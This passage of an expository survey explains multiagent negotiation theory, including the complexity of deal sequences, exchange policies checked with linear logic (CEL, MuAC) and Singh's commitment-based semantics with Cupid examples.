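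In the best allocation, Ana holds items 1, 2 and 4. Ben could hand these over one at a time, but every order passes through a combination with a total of 0, and at least one agent would refuse. The only sequence of individually rational one-item deals follows the table from top to bottom. It takes seven deals, and item 1 goes to Ana, back to Ben and then to Ana again.

Dunne proves that for two agents and m ≥ 7 items, the shortest such sequence can have at least

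(77/256) × 2ᵐ − 2

deals. With 20 items this is 315,390, although the agents could reach the same allocation in at most 20 steps if they were willing to accept temporary losses. If extra items never make an agent worse off, Dunne's lower bound for 20 items is 613. It still grows exponentially, doubling with every two items added.

Limiting how many agents can take part in a deal can have a similar effect. Dunne constructs a case with 60 items in which four agents can complete a reallocation in one deal. If only three can take part at a time, they need at least 1,023 individually rational deals. If agents can trade only in pairs, they can't complete it at all.

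### How hard it is to find a deal or predict the outcome

Allowing larger deals avoids these detours but makes the next deal harder to find. Suppose Ana has 40 parcels that are worth nothing to her, and Ben gets a utility of 1 from a load of exactly 1,000 kg and 0 from any other. A deal can raise total utility only if some set of the parcels weighs exactly 1,000 kg. Deciding whether such a set exists is the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete. A proposed load is quick to check, but no known method quickly finds one in every case. Dunne notes that deciding whether an allocation already has the highest total is no easier when extra items never make an agent worse off.

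Predicting where one-item deals can lead is harder still. In *Negotiation Can be as Hard as Planning*, Dunne and Chevaleyre assume that each agent's utility function is a short program instead of a list of values for every bundle. Deciding whether a sequence of individually rational one-item deals leads from one given allocation to another is then PSPACE-complete, meaning it is among the hardest problems that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory but possibly an enormous amount of time. Deciding whether the agents can reach a best allocation from a given start is equally hard. So is classical planning in AI, in which a program looks for a series of actions that achieves a goal.

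It is probably easier to check whether one-item deals always end at the highest total, whatever the starting allocation and whichever deals the agents choose. One allocation where the agents are stuck and another with a higher total are enough to prove that they don't. In the speaker example, these are the first and last rows of the table. Confirming that the agents are stuck takes m(n − 1) comparisons, with no need to trace a long sequence of deals. Finding such an allocation can still take exponential time with known methods. Dunne and Chevaleyre report that the question is just as hard when only pairs of items affect each other's value, so fairly ordinary preferences can make it difficult to confirm in advance that one-item deals will always reach the highest total.

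### Negotiating in practice

An agent offered a one-item deal only has to compare its bundles before and after the deal, without predicting the whole sequence, and every deal it accepts leaves it better off. The PSPACE result matters more to a designer who wants to promise a particular outcome, or to an agent that wants to steer the others toward one.

Very long sequences also require unusual preferences. Dunne calls the utility functions in these examples "highly artificial" and thinks they are unlikely in real applications. In the 20-item version, each deal adds less than 1/300,000 of the final total. If all utilities are whole numbers and the total can rise by at most 1,000, no sequence can have more than 1,000 deals. A designer can impose a similar limit by allowing only deals that raise the total by a minimum amount. If all types of deal are possible, the agents then end within that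 amount of the highest total. If they can make only one-item deals, they may stop much earlier. In Dunne's 20-item example, even a small minimum would prevent the first deal.

Getting stuck is the more realistic problem, since matched pairs like the speakers are common. Simulations of self-interested agents trading tasks compared one-item deals, clusters, swaps and multiagent deals. One-item deals reached the highest totals when there were many agents relative to tasks, and clusters did best when there were few agents relative to tasks. A designer can therefore improve results by choosing deal types to suit the market, without searching all possible deals.

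The main alternative is a combinatorial auction, in which agents bid for whole bundles and an auctioneer picks the set of bids that brings in the most money. Ben could bid for both speakers at once, so he wouldn't risk getting only one. Choosing the winning bids is also NP-hard, but Dunne and Chevaleyre acknowledge that auctioneers have methods that work well in practice. However, an auction needs an agent that is able and willing to run it, and bidders that comply with the auctioneer's decisions. If the agents can't agree on an auctioneer, they have to rely on deals among themselves.

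## Exchange policies and a logic for checking agreements

In the models so far, an agent judges a deal by comparing its utility before and after. An owner may find it easier to write an exchange policy, which is a set of rules such as "I give a lemon if I get a kiwi", and let a program apply it to every proposed exchange. Owners write their policies separately, so it is not obvious which exchanges satisfy all of them. Ceragioli and colleagues define these exchanges precisely and provide a logic in which a computer can determine whether one exists.

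### Rules, transfers and agreements

In their running example, Alice, Bob and Carl trade kiwis, lemons and mandarins. There can be several fruits of each kind, so an allocation here records how many of each kind each agent holds. A transfer moves one fruit from one agent to another, and an exchange is a collection of transfers that take place together. The same transfer can occur several times in an exchange, as when Bob gives Alice two kiwis.

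An exchange is possible if no agent gives away more than it holds at the start. Afterwards, each agent's holding of each fruit is

old holding − fruits given + fruits received.

The allocations and the possible exchanges between them form an exchange environment. It includes exchanges that an agent would not want, such as Alice giving Bob all her fruit for nothing. The agents' policies determine which exchanges they accept.

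A rule consists of a contribution, which is the set of transfers an agent offers to make, and a payoff, which is the set of transfers it requires in return. Suppose Alice has a lemon, Bob has a kiwi, and they have these rules:

- Alice: I give Bob a lemon if Bob gives me a kiwi.
- Bob: I give Alice a kiwi if anybody gives me a lemon.

Agents can use a rule as often as they like and combine several rules by adding up the contributions and the payoffs, so Alice also accepts two lemons for two kiwis. Either side of a rule can be empty, which lets an agent offer something for nothing or accept a gift, but an agent refuses gifts unless it has a rule for accepting them.

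Agents can also form a coalition with a joint policy. For example, Alice and Carl might adopt the rule that Carl gives a lemon to anyone who gives Alice a kiwi. Bob would accept this, because his rule does not specify which agent has to give him the lemon.

An exchange is an agreement if the contributions of all the agents and coalitions add up to exactly that exchange and their payoffs do too. In the swap between Alice and Bob, the transfer of the lemon is Alice's contribution and Bob's payoff, and the transfer of the kiwi is Bob's contribution and Alice's payoff.

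### A circle that no pair could make

Suppose instead that Alice has a kiwi and wants a lemon, Bob has a mandarin and wants a kiwi, and Carl has a lemon and wants a mandarin. Each will give its own fruit to anybody in return for the fruit it wants, from whoever provides it. No two of them can trade. Carl has the lemon that Alice wants, for instance, but she has no mandarin to give him. All three together can make a circular exchange:

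| Agent | Contribution | Payoff |
|---|---|---|
| Alice | Kiwi from Alice to Bob | Lemon from Carl to Alice |
| Bob | Mandarin from Bob to Carl | Kiwi from Alice to Bob |
| Carl | Lemon from Carl to Alice | Mandarin from Bob to Carl |

Both columns contain the same three transfers, so the exchange is an agreement. Each agent gives to one agent and receives its payoff from another. No agent had to know the others' policies when writing its own.

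### Paying twice for one kiwi

Under the earlier rule, Alice gives Bob a lemon for a kiwi. Under the coalition's rule, Carl gives a lemon to anyone who gives Alice a kiwi. If both rules are in force and Bob gives Alice one kiwi, he collects a lemon from Alice and another from Carl. Each rule is satisfied, but Bob has used the same kiwi for two exchanges, which Ceragioli and colleagues call double spending.

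Alice's rule and the coalition's rule each require a kiwi from Bob, but the exchange contains only one, so the same kiwi would count toward both rules. Each agent can check its own rules alone, but preventing this double spending requires adding up the payoffs across the whole exchange. If Bob gives Alice two kiwis, the sums match and the exchange is an agreement.

### Agreements that leave somebody worse off

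An agreement satisfies the agents' rules, but a rule may not serve its owner's interests. Suppose Alice values a kiwi at 3 and a lemon at 1, so she gains 2 by giving a lemon for a kiwi. If she mistakenly adds a rule that allows the opposite exchange, she may enter an agreement that leaves her 2 worse off. Conversely, if her only rule is for exchanges with Bob, then swapping her lemon for Carl's kiwi would benefit her but is not an agreement.

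A beneficial exchange for a coalition is one that leaves none of its members worse off. (The paper's word for this is "deal", which Endriss and colleagues use for any proposed exchange.) To measure benefit, Ceragioli and colleagues let each agent put a value on every item in every agent's hands. Alice might value a mandarin at 2 if she has it, at 1 if her friend Carl has it, and at 0 if Bob has it. Her utility is the sum of these values over all items, and a transfer changes it by

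value with the receiver − value with the sender.

If the transfers in each rule (contribution plus payoff) add up to at least 0 for every member of the coalition, the coalition's policy accepts only beneficial exchanges. Any exchange it accepts is a sum of rules, so each member's total is also at least 0. An owner can therefore test each rule once, before trading begins.

This test relies on additive values. Ben, who valued a pair of loudspeakers at 10 and a single one at 0, would lose by giving up an item worth 4 for one speaker but gain by giving up two such items for the pair. Therefore, no test of the rule "4 for a speaker" can be right in both cases.

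A cautious policy might reject many beneficial exchanges. Ceragioli and colleagues call a policy rational if it accepts every beneficial exchange and no others, and they prove that every coalition has such a policy. They construct it by going through all the exchanges that involve the coalition and turning each beneficial one into a rule. This is feasible only in small cases. If Alice is one of ten agents and there are twenty different items, each item can stay out of the exchange, go from her to one of the nine others, or come to her from one of them. That makes 19²⁰ combinations, or about 4 × 10²⁵.

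Even a rational policy cannot protect an agent from trades between others. If Carl sells a mandarin to Bob, Alice's utility falls by 1. Ceragioli and colleagues prove that no agreement leaves any agent worse off if policies are rational and each agent puts one fixed value on anything that belongs to somebody else. As with other deals without payments, a series of these agreements may still end before reaching the highest total utility.

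### A logic in which assumptions run out

In ordinary logic, a proof can use the same fact any number of times. From "Alice has a lemon" and "if Alice has a lemon, then Bob has a lemon", we can conclude that both of them have one. This reasoning is correct for facts but wrong for a single lemon that Alice hands to Bob. Linear logic, which Jean-Yves Girard introduced in 1987, requires a proof to use each assumption exactly once, so a proof that uses Alice's lemon to conclude that Bob has one cannot also conclude that Alice still has it.

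Harland and Winikoff (2002), in *Agent Negotiation as Proof Search in Linear Logic*, explain the main symbols with a restaurant menu:

- A ⊗ B means one A and one B, like a main course and a drink.
- A & B means one of the two, and the customer chooses, like tea or coffee.
- A ⊕ B means one of the two, and the customer does not choose, like fruit or seafood depending on the season.
- !A means as many as the customer likes, including none, like all the chips you can eat.

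Linear implication, A ⊸ B, uses up A to produce B. If l@A means that Alice has a lemon, then l@A ⊸ l@B is the transfer of that lemon to Bob. A sequent puts the assumptions to the left of the sign ⊢ and the conclusion to the right. The sequent

l@A, l@A ⊸ l@B ⊢ l@B

is valid. Replacing its conclusion with l@A ⊗ l@B makes it invalid, because there is only one lemon. In the logic of Ceragioli and colleagues, which they call CEL, the fruit and the transfers are ordinary linear assumptions, while the policy rules carry the sign "!". Alice can run out of lemons, but she cannot run out of her willingness to trade them.

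### Why circular promises deadlock

Linear logic alone does not produce the circular exchange. Bartoletti and Zunino (2010) illustrate the difficulty in *A Calculus of Contracting Processes* with two children, also called Alice and Bob. Alice will lend her toy airplane if she can borrow Bob's bike, and Bob will lend his bike if he can borrow the airplane. Let a mean that Alice lends the airplane and b that Bob lends the bike. With ordinary implication, the promises are b → a and a → b. Both are true if neither child lends anything, so one cannot prove from them that the children lend their toys.

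Bartoletti and Zunino add a second kind of implication, contractual implication, written p ↠ q. Its central axiom is

(p ↠ p) → p.

By the logic's axiom, an agent that promises p on condition that p happens has in effect promised p. The children's promises b ↠ a and a ↠ b combine into b ↠ b, so b follows by the axiom, and a then follows from b and Alice's promise. The same argument works for any number of agents. In an online sale, the client promises to click "pay" if the seller ships, the bank promises to transfer the money if the client clicks, and the seller promises to ship if the bank transfers the money. All three actions follow from these promises.

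Bartoletti and Zunino had to base their logic on intuitionistic logic, which does not assume that every statement is either true or false. Adding that assumption would make p ↠ q equivalent to q, so every conditional promise would become unconditional. *Vicious circles in contracts and in logic* (Bartoletti, Cimoli and colleagues, 2015) later connected the logic to a model that treats contracts as games.

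Agents still have to choose their conditions carefully. In another of Bartoletti and Zunino's examples, retailers at a dinner each own several pieces of one kind of cutlery, and each needs a complete set to eat. Suppose there are three retailers, one with forks, one with knives and one with spoons. If the fork owner and the spoon owner each swap a piece with the knife owner, the knife owner can eat, but the fork owner still has no spoon. A safer promise is "I give each of you a fork if I get a knife and a spoon." If all three make promises of this kind, their promises imply in the logic that everyone gets a full set.

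Contractual implication does not by itself prevent double spending. Suppose Alice and Carl each promise Bob a lemon if he gives Alice a kiwi, and he promises the kiwi in return for both lemons. All three transfers can be derived in Bartoletti and Zunino's logic, because the fact "Bob gives Alice a kiwi" can satisfy both promises. CEL therefore uses a linear version of contractual implication, which counts each transfer. With two matching promises, a proof in CEL can derive the two children's loans only together, whereas a proof in the original logic can derive one loan without mentioning the other.

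### Proving the three-way exchange

Let k, l and m stand for kiwi, lemon and mandarin, and A, B and C for the agents. The three transfers in the circle are:

- a = k@A ⊸ k@B (Alice's kiwi goes to Bob)
- b = m@B ⊸ m@C (Bob's mandarin goes to Carl)
- c = l@C ⊸ l@A (Carl's lemon goes to Alice)

The goal is to get from k@A ⊗ m@B ⊗ l@C to k@B ⊗ m@C ⊗ l@A. The proof has four steps.

1. Select rules. Alice will take a lemon from either of the others and give a kiwi to either, so her rule has four versions. Bob and Carl have four each as well. Because rules carry the sign "!", the proof can pick one version for each agent and ignore the other nine. It picks c ↠ a for Alice, a ↠ b for Bob and b ↠ c for Carl.
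2. Combine them. CEL allows a proof to merge contracts by putting their conditions together and their promises together. The result is (c ⊗ a ⊗ b) ↠ (a ⊗ b ⊗ c).
3. Match the two sides. They contain the same three transfers, so the proof can replace the combined contract with the transfers themselves, a ⊗ b ⊗ c.
4. Carry out the transfers. Transfer a turns k@A into k@B, b turns m@B into m@C, and c turns l@C into l@A. This uses every fruit and every transfer exactly once and produces the goal.

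An attempt at double spending fails in the third step. Combining one use each of Alice's rule, the coalition's rule and Bob's rule gives a contract that requires two kiwis but promises only one, so the sides do not match. Using Bob's rule twice gives two kiwis and two lemons on each side. The proof can then continue, provided Bob has two kiwis.

Ceragioli and colleagues prove that this works in general. The sequent

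policies, current allocation ⊢ new allocation

is valid exactly when some agreement leads from the current allocation to the new one. A proof is therefore a certificate that anybody can check without asking the agents whether they consent. They also prove that validity is decidable, meaning that an algorithm exists that always stops with the right answer, yes or no.

### Temporary debts

So far, agents could give away only what they held at the start. Suppose Alice has nothing, Bob has two mandarins and Carl has a lemon. Bob will give Alice both mandarins for a lemon, and Carl will give a lemon for one mandarin. Alice, who accepts both trades, could act as a middleman and keep a mandarin. But she cannot start, because she has neither the lemon Bob wants nor the mandarin Carl wants.

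If the agents can incur temporary debts, the condition for giving something away becomes

items given ≤ items held at the start + items received in the same exchange.

Carl gives Alice the lemon, Alice gives it to Bob, Bob gives Alice two mandarins, and she gives one of them to Carl. Alice receives one lemon and gives one, and receives two mandarins and gives one, so the condition holds for both fruits. At the end, Bob has the lemon, and Alice and Carl each have a mandarin. Because somebody has to go first, the agents need to trust each other or use a trusted third party.

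In a proof, the lemon now has to move twice, from l@C to l@A and from l@A to l@B. CEL's other rules do not allow a transfer to start from the result of another transfer. The cut rule does:

if Φ ⊢ σ and Φ′, σ ⊢ φ, then Φ, Φ′ ⊢ φ.

The cut rule lets a proof establish an intermediate result σ and use it later as an assumption. In many logics the rule only shortens proofs. Bartoletti and Zunino, for example, prove that anything provable in their logic can be proved without it. In CEL, however, the rule makes new exchanges provable, and validity remains decidable.

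Ceragioli and colleagues state that proofs with the cut rule correspond exactly to agreements with debts, but the definition of these agreements, taken literally, also allows some exchanges that cannot be proved. Under the new condition, Alice and Bob can give each other a kiwi when neither has one, since each receives as many as it gives. A policy might even require this exchange in return for a real mandarin. The logic rules it out because neither transfer has a kiwi to start from, and this stricter treatment is more sensible than the definition's.

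*Automata for Specifying and Orchestrating Service Contracts* (2016) discusses another way to represent debts, a linear logic that records them as negative atoms. If Bob wants to borrow an airplane and a car in return for his bike, his contract is airplane⊥ ⊗ car⊥ ⊗ bike. The bike is available at once, and the two negative atoms are debts that the other agents' contributions can cancel.

### Deciding in principle and in practice

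To show that an algorithm exists, Ceragioli and colleagues reduce the matching step to arithmetic. Suppose a proof uses Alice's rule x times, Bob's y times and Carl's z times. Alice promises transfer a each time her rule is used, and Bob requires it each time his is used, so x = y. Similarly, transfer b gives y = z, and transfer c gives z = x. The only solutions therefore have x = y = z, which means the proof repeats the same circular exchange some number of times.

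With more rules there may be infinitely many solutions, but a 19th-century theorem guarantees that all of them are sums of finitely many basic ones. The algorithm computes these basic solutions and treats each as a bundle of transfers. It then decides whether some combination of bundles leads to the new allocation. This is a question about Petri nets, which are diagrams of places that hold tokens and transitions that move them. Each place stands for one agent's holding of one kind of fruit, and each token stands for one piece. Ernst Mayr published an algorithm for such questions in 1981.

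An algorithm that always stops may still take far too long. *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources* (Ceragioli, Degano and colleagues, 2024) develops a closely related logic and leaves its exact complexity to future work. The complexity of some similar logics is known, but those results do not settle the question. Bartoletti and Zunino's logic is PSPACE-complete, although they found their proof-search program fast enough for their small examples. *Modelling Multilateral Negotiation in Linear Logic* (Porello and Endriss) reports that linear logic with only ⊗ and ⊸ is NP-complete, and that adding & and ⊕ makes it PSPACE-complete. Neither fragment has the reusable rules that exchange policies need.

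A simple example shows that the problem is hard even without debts. Suppose Alice has 30 different items and will give them to Bob only in certain bundles of three, while Bob takes any item for free. An agreement can move all 30 items only if some of Alice's bundles together contain each item exactly once. Deciding whether such bundles exist is the exact cover problem, which is NP-complete. Without debts, no item moves more than once, so an agreement over 30 items contains at most 30 transfers, and a program can quickly check a proposed agreement along with the rules that justify it. If the policies list all their rules, finding an agreement without debts is therefore NP-complete, as are many scheduling problems that companies solve every day.

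With debts, an item can pass through many hands, and this argument no longer applies. Two groups of researchers proved in 2021 that the worst-case time for the general Petri net problem grows faster than any fixed tower of exponentials. The problem for exchange policies may be easier, because they may produce only easy nets.

Checking a proof takes much less time than finding one. In the later paper, Ceragioli and colleagues show that the checking time is proportional to the proof's length, which depends on the size of the exchange and on the conditions in the rules it uses, not on how many agents are on the platform. One agent can therefore search for a proof and the others can check it.

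### What earlier uses of linear logic left out

Harland and Winikoff represented each offer as a linear implication from what an agent requires to what it supplies. In one example, agent A needs clothing and food and will pay money for jewels. Agent B gives food for money and jewels for clothing, and agent C gives clothing to anyone for free. C gives clothing to A and B, B then gives A jewels, A pays B for them, and B gives A food in return for the money. Ordinary linear implication is sufficient here because C's free clothing lets the exchanges start, whereas nobody in the fruit circle gives anything away.

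They also describe a version that tracks who owns what, in which one agent's rule moves both sides of a swap. If Alice's rule swaps her kiwi for anyone's lemon, a proof can include a swap that takes Carl's lemon and leaves him with a kiwi he never asked for. A further swap with Bob would get Carl his mandarin, but the proof could end before that swap. CEL avoids this by requiring a matching rule from each agent that gives something up. However, Harland and Winikoff's version can express who makes a choice. In an offer of "food ⊕ money", the supplier chooses, so the offer is no use to an agent that needs money, because the supplier may choose food. CEL cannot express either side's choice, but Ceragioli and colleagues plan to add disjunction.

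In *Partial Deduction for Linear Logic*, Küngas and Matskin (2005) used proofs to generate offers. An agent first tries to prove that it can reach its goal alone. If it fails, it uses the unfinished proof to work out what to ask for. For example, an agent that wants a cake, has flour, and can make a cake from flour and eggs will find that it lacks eggs, and can then request them from others. Ceragioli and colleagues instead take the offers as given and check which of them fit together.

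Porello and Endriss translated the deals and utilities of Endriss's earlier work into linear logic. If s is a loudspeaker and u a unit of utility, Ana's preferences become

(s ⊸ u⁴) & (s ⊗ s ⊸ u⁵),

where u⁴ means four units. The value of a bundle is the largest number of units that a proof can derive from it. Whether a deal is individually rational then becomes a question of provability, and so does whether a sequence of deals can reach the highest total utility. This approach can represent loudspeakers that are worth more as a pair, which the additive values of Ceragioli and colleagues cannot. But it requires everyone's utilities as input, whereas a policy reveals only which trades its owner will accept.

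### MuAC and its blockchain design

A formula full of arrows is a poor way for people to express what they want. *Policies for Fair Exchanges of Resources* therefore introduces MuAC, a language for writing policies. Its examples come from a fictional card game whose players trade cards. One of Bob's rules reads:

Gives(Me, light_weapon, u) :- Gives(u, healing_potion, Me) with is_paladin(u)

Bob's rule is to give a light weapon to any member of his guild, the paladins, who gives him a healing potion. A program translates such rules into a logic called MuACL, which extends CEL with an ordinary, non-linear part, so a proof can use the fact that Carl is a paladin as often as necessary, although Bob can use a potion only once. MuACL also lets agents receive gifts without a special rule, so the payoffs they require may be only part of the exchange, as long as those payoffs don't overlap.

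Ceragioli and colleagues prove that MuACL cannot be translated into ordinary linear logic by replacing contractual implication and leaving the other operators in place. This result applies only to translations that work formula by formula. Their decision procedure replaces contracts with ordinary implications, but only after examining all the policies together.

MuACL is also decidable. Besides checking a given allocation, an algorithm can take a list of cards a player wants and either find an exchange that provides them, with debts if necessary, or establish that none exists. This is possible because cards are never created or destroyed, so there are only finitely many allocations to check.

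The paper also describes how to run this system on a blockchain, a ledger shared by many computers. The cards are non-fungible tokens, which are digital items with a recorded owner. A smart contract, a program that runs on the blockchain and that nobody can change, holds the players' tokens and publishes their policies. An exchange takes four steps:

1. Alice asks a program on her own computer for a heavy weapon.
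2. The program downloads the policies and searches for an exchange and a proof.
3. If Alice approves, it sends the proof to the smart contract.
4. The contract checks the proof and reassigns the tokens.

The other players do not have to approve, because they already consented through their policies. Alice's computer does the search because users of blockchains such as Ethereum pay for every instruction a contract executes. The contract acts as the trusted third party, so nobody can take a card and then refuse to deliver their own. Ceragioli and colleagues only outline the program and report no measurements, so it is unknown how long the search would take with thousands of players.

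The design protects players from exchanges that violate their policies, but not from policies they wrote badly. It also gives an advantage to whoever proposes an exchange, because the public policies reveal the worst terms each player will accept, and the proposer's program can search for those terms. For example, if Alice publishes that she will sell a spell book for either one potion or two, nobody will offer her two.

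MuAC also cannot directly express amounts of money, so a designer has to write a rule for each rate of exchange. It cannot express negative conditions, such as "I give Bob an apple if he gives nothing to Carl." It does not represent time either, so all transfers in an exchange take effect together. This is reasonable for tokens that a contract already holds, but not when one agent hands over a bicycle on Monday and the other hands over a guitar on Friday.

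## Commitments as records of who owes what to whom

On Monday evening, after Ana has delivered her bicycle, Ben holds both the bicycle and the guitar. This allocation does not show that he owes her the guitar and 3 by Friday, because it would be the same if the bicycle had been a gift. A program that reminds Ben of his debt, or sends a complaint about it on Ana's behalf, needs a record of who owes what to whom, on what condition and by when. Researchers on multiagent systems call such a record a commitment.

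### From private beliefs to public promises

Commitments became important when researchers tried to define what agents' messages mean. Early message languages based their definitions on the sender's beliefs and intentions. In Arcol, which France Télécom developed in the early 1990s, an agent could tell another agent a fact only if it believed the fact and could establish that the other agent did not. This rule forbids some useful messages. For example, once Ana and Ben have agreed on a price of 3, neither may confirm it, because the other already believes that the price is 3.

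Outside observers cannot check whether an agent follows such a rule, because different firms build the agents and many programs have no component that an observer could identify as a belief. In *A Social Semantics for Agent Communication Languages*, Singh (1999) therefore considered these definitions unsuitable for most systems of independently built agents. If messages create public commitments instead, Ben's message "I'll bring the guitar on Friday" binds him whatever he privately intends, and anyone who saw the message can check on Friday whether the guitar has arrived.

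A commitment can exist without a matching intention. In *Commitments in multiagent systems*, Singh gives the example of an airline that sells 120 tickets for a plane with 100 seats. The airline is committed to every ticket holder but does not intend to board them all, because it expects some not to turn up. If its commitments depended on its intentions, some ticket holders would have no claim to a seat, and nobody could say which ones.

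Other researchers had defined a promise as a mutual belief, in which each agent believes the promise holds, believes the other believes it, and so on without end. Singh objects that agents generally cannot create such a belief by exchanging messages that may arrive late. The sender of the last message never knows whether it has arrived.

We can establish that an agent has broken a commitment without knowing its beliefs or goals. For example, a friend who promises a lift to the airport and forgets has broken the promise, whatever the friend was thinking. Beliefs and goals help predict whether an agent will keep its word, and the cognitive scientist Cristiano Castelfranchi gives them a larger role in his account of commitments.

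### The parts of a commitment

The usual notation is

C(debtor, creditor, antecedent, consequent).

It means that the debtor is committed to the creditor to bring about the consequent if the antecedent holds. Ben's promise to Ana is

C(Ben, Ana, Ana delivers the bicycle on Monday, Ben delivers the guitar and 3 by Friday).

This commitment does not oblige Ana to deliver anything. To bind both of them, the agreement must also contain a commitment with Ana as debtor and Ben as creditor. A commitment is unconditional if its antecedent is "true".

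The creditor need not be the one who benefits. If a shipper promises a merchant to deliver a parcel to a customer, the merchant is the creditor, so the merchant, rather than the customer, can release the shipper from the promise. *An ontology for commitments in multiagent systems* (Singh, 1999) also includes a context group, such as the marketplace where the agents trade. The group's rules apply to the commitment, and the group settles disputes about it.

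Agents can also commit themselves to claims, as Ana does when she says that the bicycle's tires are good. Ben's promise instead commits him to doing something. Singh's *Semantical Considerations on Dialectical and Practical Commitments* calls claims dialectical commitments and promises practical ones, and shows that their logic differs. Someone who claims that interest rates are low and also claims that bond yields are up has claimed both at once. But a merchant who promises to ship goods and also promises to send a warranty may do the two on different days, so the promises do not automatically amount to a promise that both things will be true at the same moment.

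### The life cycle

*A First-Order Formalization of Commitments and Goals for Planning* (Meneguzzi, Telang and Singh, 2013) includes a diagram of the several states a practical commitment passes through.

| State | Meaning | Ben's commitment to Ana |
|---|---|---|
| Conditional | The antecedent does not hold yet | Ben has promised, and Ana still has the bicycle |
| Detached | The antecedent holds, so the debtor now owes the consequent | Ana has delivered the bicycle |
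| Satisfied | The consequent holds | Ben has delivered the guitar and the 3 |
| Violated | The debtor has failed to do what it owed | Friday has passed and Ben has not paid |
| Expired | The antecedent can no longer come true in time | Monday has passed and Ana has not delivered |
| Terminated | The creditor has released the debtor, or the debtor has withdrawn before owing anything | Ben has withdrawn his offer before Ana's delivery |

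The agents can also suspend a commitment and reactivate it later. Ben can satisfy his commitment by handing over the guitar and the money early, even if Ana never detaches it. If the commitment expires, neither agent has broken it, because Ben owed nothing until Ana delivered and this commitment did not require her to deliver.

Definitions of a violation differ. In the rules of Meneguzzi and colleagues, a debtor violates a commitment by canceling it after the creditor has detached it. In *Cupid*, Chopra and Singh (2015) count a missed deadline as a violation. A deadline is more useful to an observer because a debtor that does nothing may never announce a cancellation.

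### Who may change a commitment

Singh's 1999 ontology lists six operations on commitments.

| Operation | Effect | Who may perform it |
|---|---|---|
| Create | Brings the commitment into existence | The debtor |
| Discharge | Satisfies it | The debtor, by bringing about the consequent |
| Cancel | Revokes it | The debtor, subject to the group's rules |
| Release | Frees the debtor without counting as success or failure | The creditor or the group |
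| Delegate | Makes another agent the debtor | The new debtor or the group |
| Assign | Makes another agent the creditor | The present creditor, if authorized, or the group |

An agent can perform most of these operations by sending a message. Discharge is the exception, because a message saying that Ben has paid Ana is not usually enough to discharge his commitment to pay her.

In Singh's later essay, the old debtor rather than the new one delegates a commitment. Ben could then pass his debt to a cousin who never pays, and Ana's claim would lose most of its value. Under the 1999 version, the cousin would at least have to agree, unless the group imposed the change. Neither version gives Ana a veto, so marketplace designers who want to protect creditors have to add one to the rules.

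Castelfranchi would also require the creditor to accept a commitment before it exists, because otherwise an agent could "commit" to harming somebody. Singh replies that a malicious agent can do harm anyway, and that requiring acceptance misdescribes ordinary offers. A merchant who quotes a price is bound by the offer from the start, even if the customer says nothing for a week before buying.

They disagree about cancellation as well. Singh lets a debtor cancel at will and leaves it to the group to respond. A marketplace might not penalize a merchant that refunds a customer after a tsunami destroys its factory, but it might expel one that cancels because it can now get a higher price. Singh argues that only someone who controls all the agents could prevent cancellation altogether. But the freedom to cancel makes a commitment less dependable while it is still conditional. If Ben may withdraw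 his offer without penalty while Ana is on her way with the bicycle, she has little reason to rely on it.

### A purchase in Cupid

Cupid is a language in which a designer defines commitments in terms of messages and deadlines. King, Günay and colleagues (2017), in *Tosca*, use it to define a merchant's commitment to a customer. With the names written out, the definition is:

```
commitment Purchase Merchant to Customer
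create quote
detach payment[, quote + 10]
discharge shipment[, payment + 5]
```

The merchant creates the commitment by sending a quote. The customer detaches it by paying within 10 time units of the quote, and the merchant discharges it by shipping within 5 units of the payment. The blank before each comma means there is no earliest time.

Three orders, each with a quote at time 0, show the possible outcomes.

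| Order | Payment | Shipment | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 6 | 9 | Detached at 6, satisfied at 9 |
| 2 | None | None | Expired at 10 |
| 3 | 6 | 12 | Detached at 6, violated at 11 |

The merchant in order 3 had to ship before 6 + 5 = 11, and shipping at 12 does not undo the violation. Cupid's deadlines are strict, so a payment at exactly 10 would be too late. If the customer in order 2 pays at 12, the merchant can keep the money and ship nothing without violating this commitment. A careful designer would add a second commitment to return late payments.

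Cupid works out the state of each commitment from a database of messages instead of storing it. Every message carries an order number. A program finds the detached commitments by matching each quote with a payment for the same order and keeping the pairs in which the payment was on time. It finds the violated ones by taking the detached commitments whose shipping deadline has passed and removing those with a timely shipment. A single definition therefore covers any number of orders, and the merchant can check them with ordinary database software.

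Chopra and Singh also describe mistakes that are easy to make when writing commitments. Suppose a merchant commits, for every price and every item, to deliver the item if the customer pays the price. After a single payment, the merchant would owe every item. If the commitment instead covers whatever item and price the customer names in the payment, the customer could demand anything for one cent. To avoid both problems, the designer has to tie the payment and the delivery to the item and price in a particular offer.

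A commitment with no deadline creates a different problem, because it can never be violated. A merchant that promises to ship after payment, but gives no latest time, could always still ship tomorrow. Chopra and Singh prove that every detached commitment ends in discharge or violation within a finite time if the deadlines for discharging it are finite and are measured only from its creation or detachment.

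### What messages mean and how much freedom they leave

A designer can specify a purchase as a fixed sequence of messages, such as a quote, an acceptance, a shipment and a payment. A customer that pays at once without sending an acceptance breaks the protocol, even though the merchant would welcome the money. Winikoff, Liu and Harland call such specifications brittle in *Enhancing Commitment Machines*.

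The designer can instead define each message by its effect on commitments. Chopra and Singh (2012), in *Interaction-Oriented Software Engineering*, do this for a patient who books an appointment with a doctor:

- Available slots: the doctor commits to confirming a listed slot if the patient commits to it.
- Select slot: the patient commits to turning up at that time.
- Confirm slot: the doctor commits to turning up at that time.

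Suppose Alessia, the doctor, offers appointments at 14:00 and 16:00. When Bianca selects 14:00, she commits to turning up and detaches Alessia's commitment to confirm. Alessia discharges that commitment by confirming, and both now have to turn up.

An observer can judge whether an agent has complied by checking only that it owes nothing when the interaction ends. The customer in the purchase can therefore pay before or after the shipment, and the merchant can ship early if it trusts the customer. Yolum and Singh show in *Commitment Machines* that a protocol defined through commitments allows the original message sequences as well as others that deal with exceptions and opportunities. A designer can also compile the protocol into a finite state machine, a fixed table of states and permitted moves, for programs that cannot reason about commitments.

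Commitments also leave agents free to decide how to fulfill them. In one of Singh's examples, a merchant commits to supplying a certain type of cello string and may send the oldest one in stock or the one on the nearest shelf. If the commitment required the oldest string, the customer could not check whether the merchant had complied, and the merchant could not reorganize its warehouse without renegotiating.

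The agents still have to share conventions about what messages mean. A stockbroker's price quote usually reports the last known trading price, while a shop's quote is an offer to sell. An offer between businesses may be valid for 30 days, while an airline's offer may be valid for a minute. If one agent treats a quote as information and the other treats it as an offer, they will disagree about whether a commitment exists.

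### Who moves first

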